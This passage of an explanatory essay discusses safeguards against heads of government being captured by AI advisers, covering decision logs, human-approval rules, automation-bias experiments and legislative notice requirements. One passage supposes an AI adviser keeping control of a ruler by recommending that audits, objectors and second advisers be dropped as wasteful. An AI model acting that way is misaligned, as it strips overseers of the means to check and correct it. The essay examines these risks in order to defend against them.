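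Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that officials write a record before anyone acts. It lists who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the decision could still be undone. They warn that such a record makes people answerable, meaning they have to explain themselves, but does not by itself make them accountable, because that requires consequences. They think the most telling figure is how many decisions changed after someone objected, which a ruler could count in her own office. If she approved 400 of the AI's recommendations in a year and objections changed none of them, either the system is extraordinarily good or the objections are not being taken seriously.

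Logs can't undo an action such as a missile launch. They may deter an aide or a vendor who expects someone to read them, but a president can dispute the duty to keep them, as Trump's administration has. Logs also can't show what the ruler would have decided with different information, which is half of the test for capture.

### A human has to decide

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. A rule like this can stop a system from launching an attack on its own, whether through malfunction or by design, and give a person the chance to notice that something is wrong.

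A well-known example predates modern AI. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. He thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He could check the system's report because he had information and judgement that did not come from it.

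The president in the missile case had neither, yet she would satisfy the rule because she read the summary, weighed the 60 percent estimate, considered three options and signed. A president who ordered a strike because her adviser had picked an alarm that sounds too often would satisfy it too. A rule that requires a human decision applies only to the fifth row of the table, but capture can be complete by the fourth.

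Experiments suggest that giving a person the final say is a weak safeguard, even when nobody is trying to steer the decision. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people made decisions with advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. They overrode it in 30.5 percent of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected good advice. They accepted about three fifths of the bad advice. By these figures, people were right about 64 percent of the time, less often than the AI alone. Richer displays led people to agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at spotting its mistakes.

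Hill explains how a signature can mean little even when everyone involved is competent. Analysts may conclude, with moderate confidence, that an option is best if demand holds up and a supplier stays in business. After two rounds of summarising, the executive reads that analysis identifies the option as optimal. Hill calls this loss of conditions and doubts "qualification attrition". It means the person signing can see, understand and challenge only some of the grounds the decision needs. Nobody has yet tested this theory, but it suggests a better rule, under which the person signing would have to see the main doubts and at least one source from outside the system, hear an objector first, and have time to refuse.

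Governments would find that rule much harder to verify. Each side can show the other that its procedures require a person's approval, but not that its president understood what she approved, and both would keep their presidents' sources secret. The stronger rule is therefore more useful inside a government, where officials can enforce it, than as a promise between rivals.

It also takes time that a president may not have at midnight. Hill suggests that when the person signing can't have adequate access to the reasons for a decision, it may be better to commit to less, or to something reversible. The president could move her own aircraft out of range and phone the neighbour's chief of staff. If the 60 percent turned out to be wrong, she could bring the aircraft back.

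### The people around the ruler

All of these safeguards depend on the ruler wanting them. She picks the second adviser, protects the objector and orders the audit, and if she is already under the AI's influence, she may see no need for any of them. An AI trying to keep control could also recommend dropping them one by one as wasteful. Someone she can't dismiss therefore needs the power to require them.

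Bryson wants a network around powerful people that would include them. She agreed to be interviewed partly because South Korea's efforts to hold its presidents to account had impressed her. Two years earlier, on the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law. The National Assembly voted to end it within about three hours, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. AI had no known part in this, but the episode shows that a network can act in time to stop a decision.

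It worked that quickly because Yoon announced the decree on television and the constitution let the Assembly cancel it. The public might learn that a president had ended an outside audit of his AI adviser only from a procurement notice, and would not learn of a secret strike until it was over. A legislature could extend the same protection to AI advice by requiring the government to notify it whenever a ruler changes her AI supplier, cancels an audit or switches off a log. Those notices would reveal no military secrets, and opponents would learn of the changes in time to reverse them.
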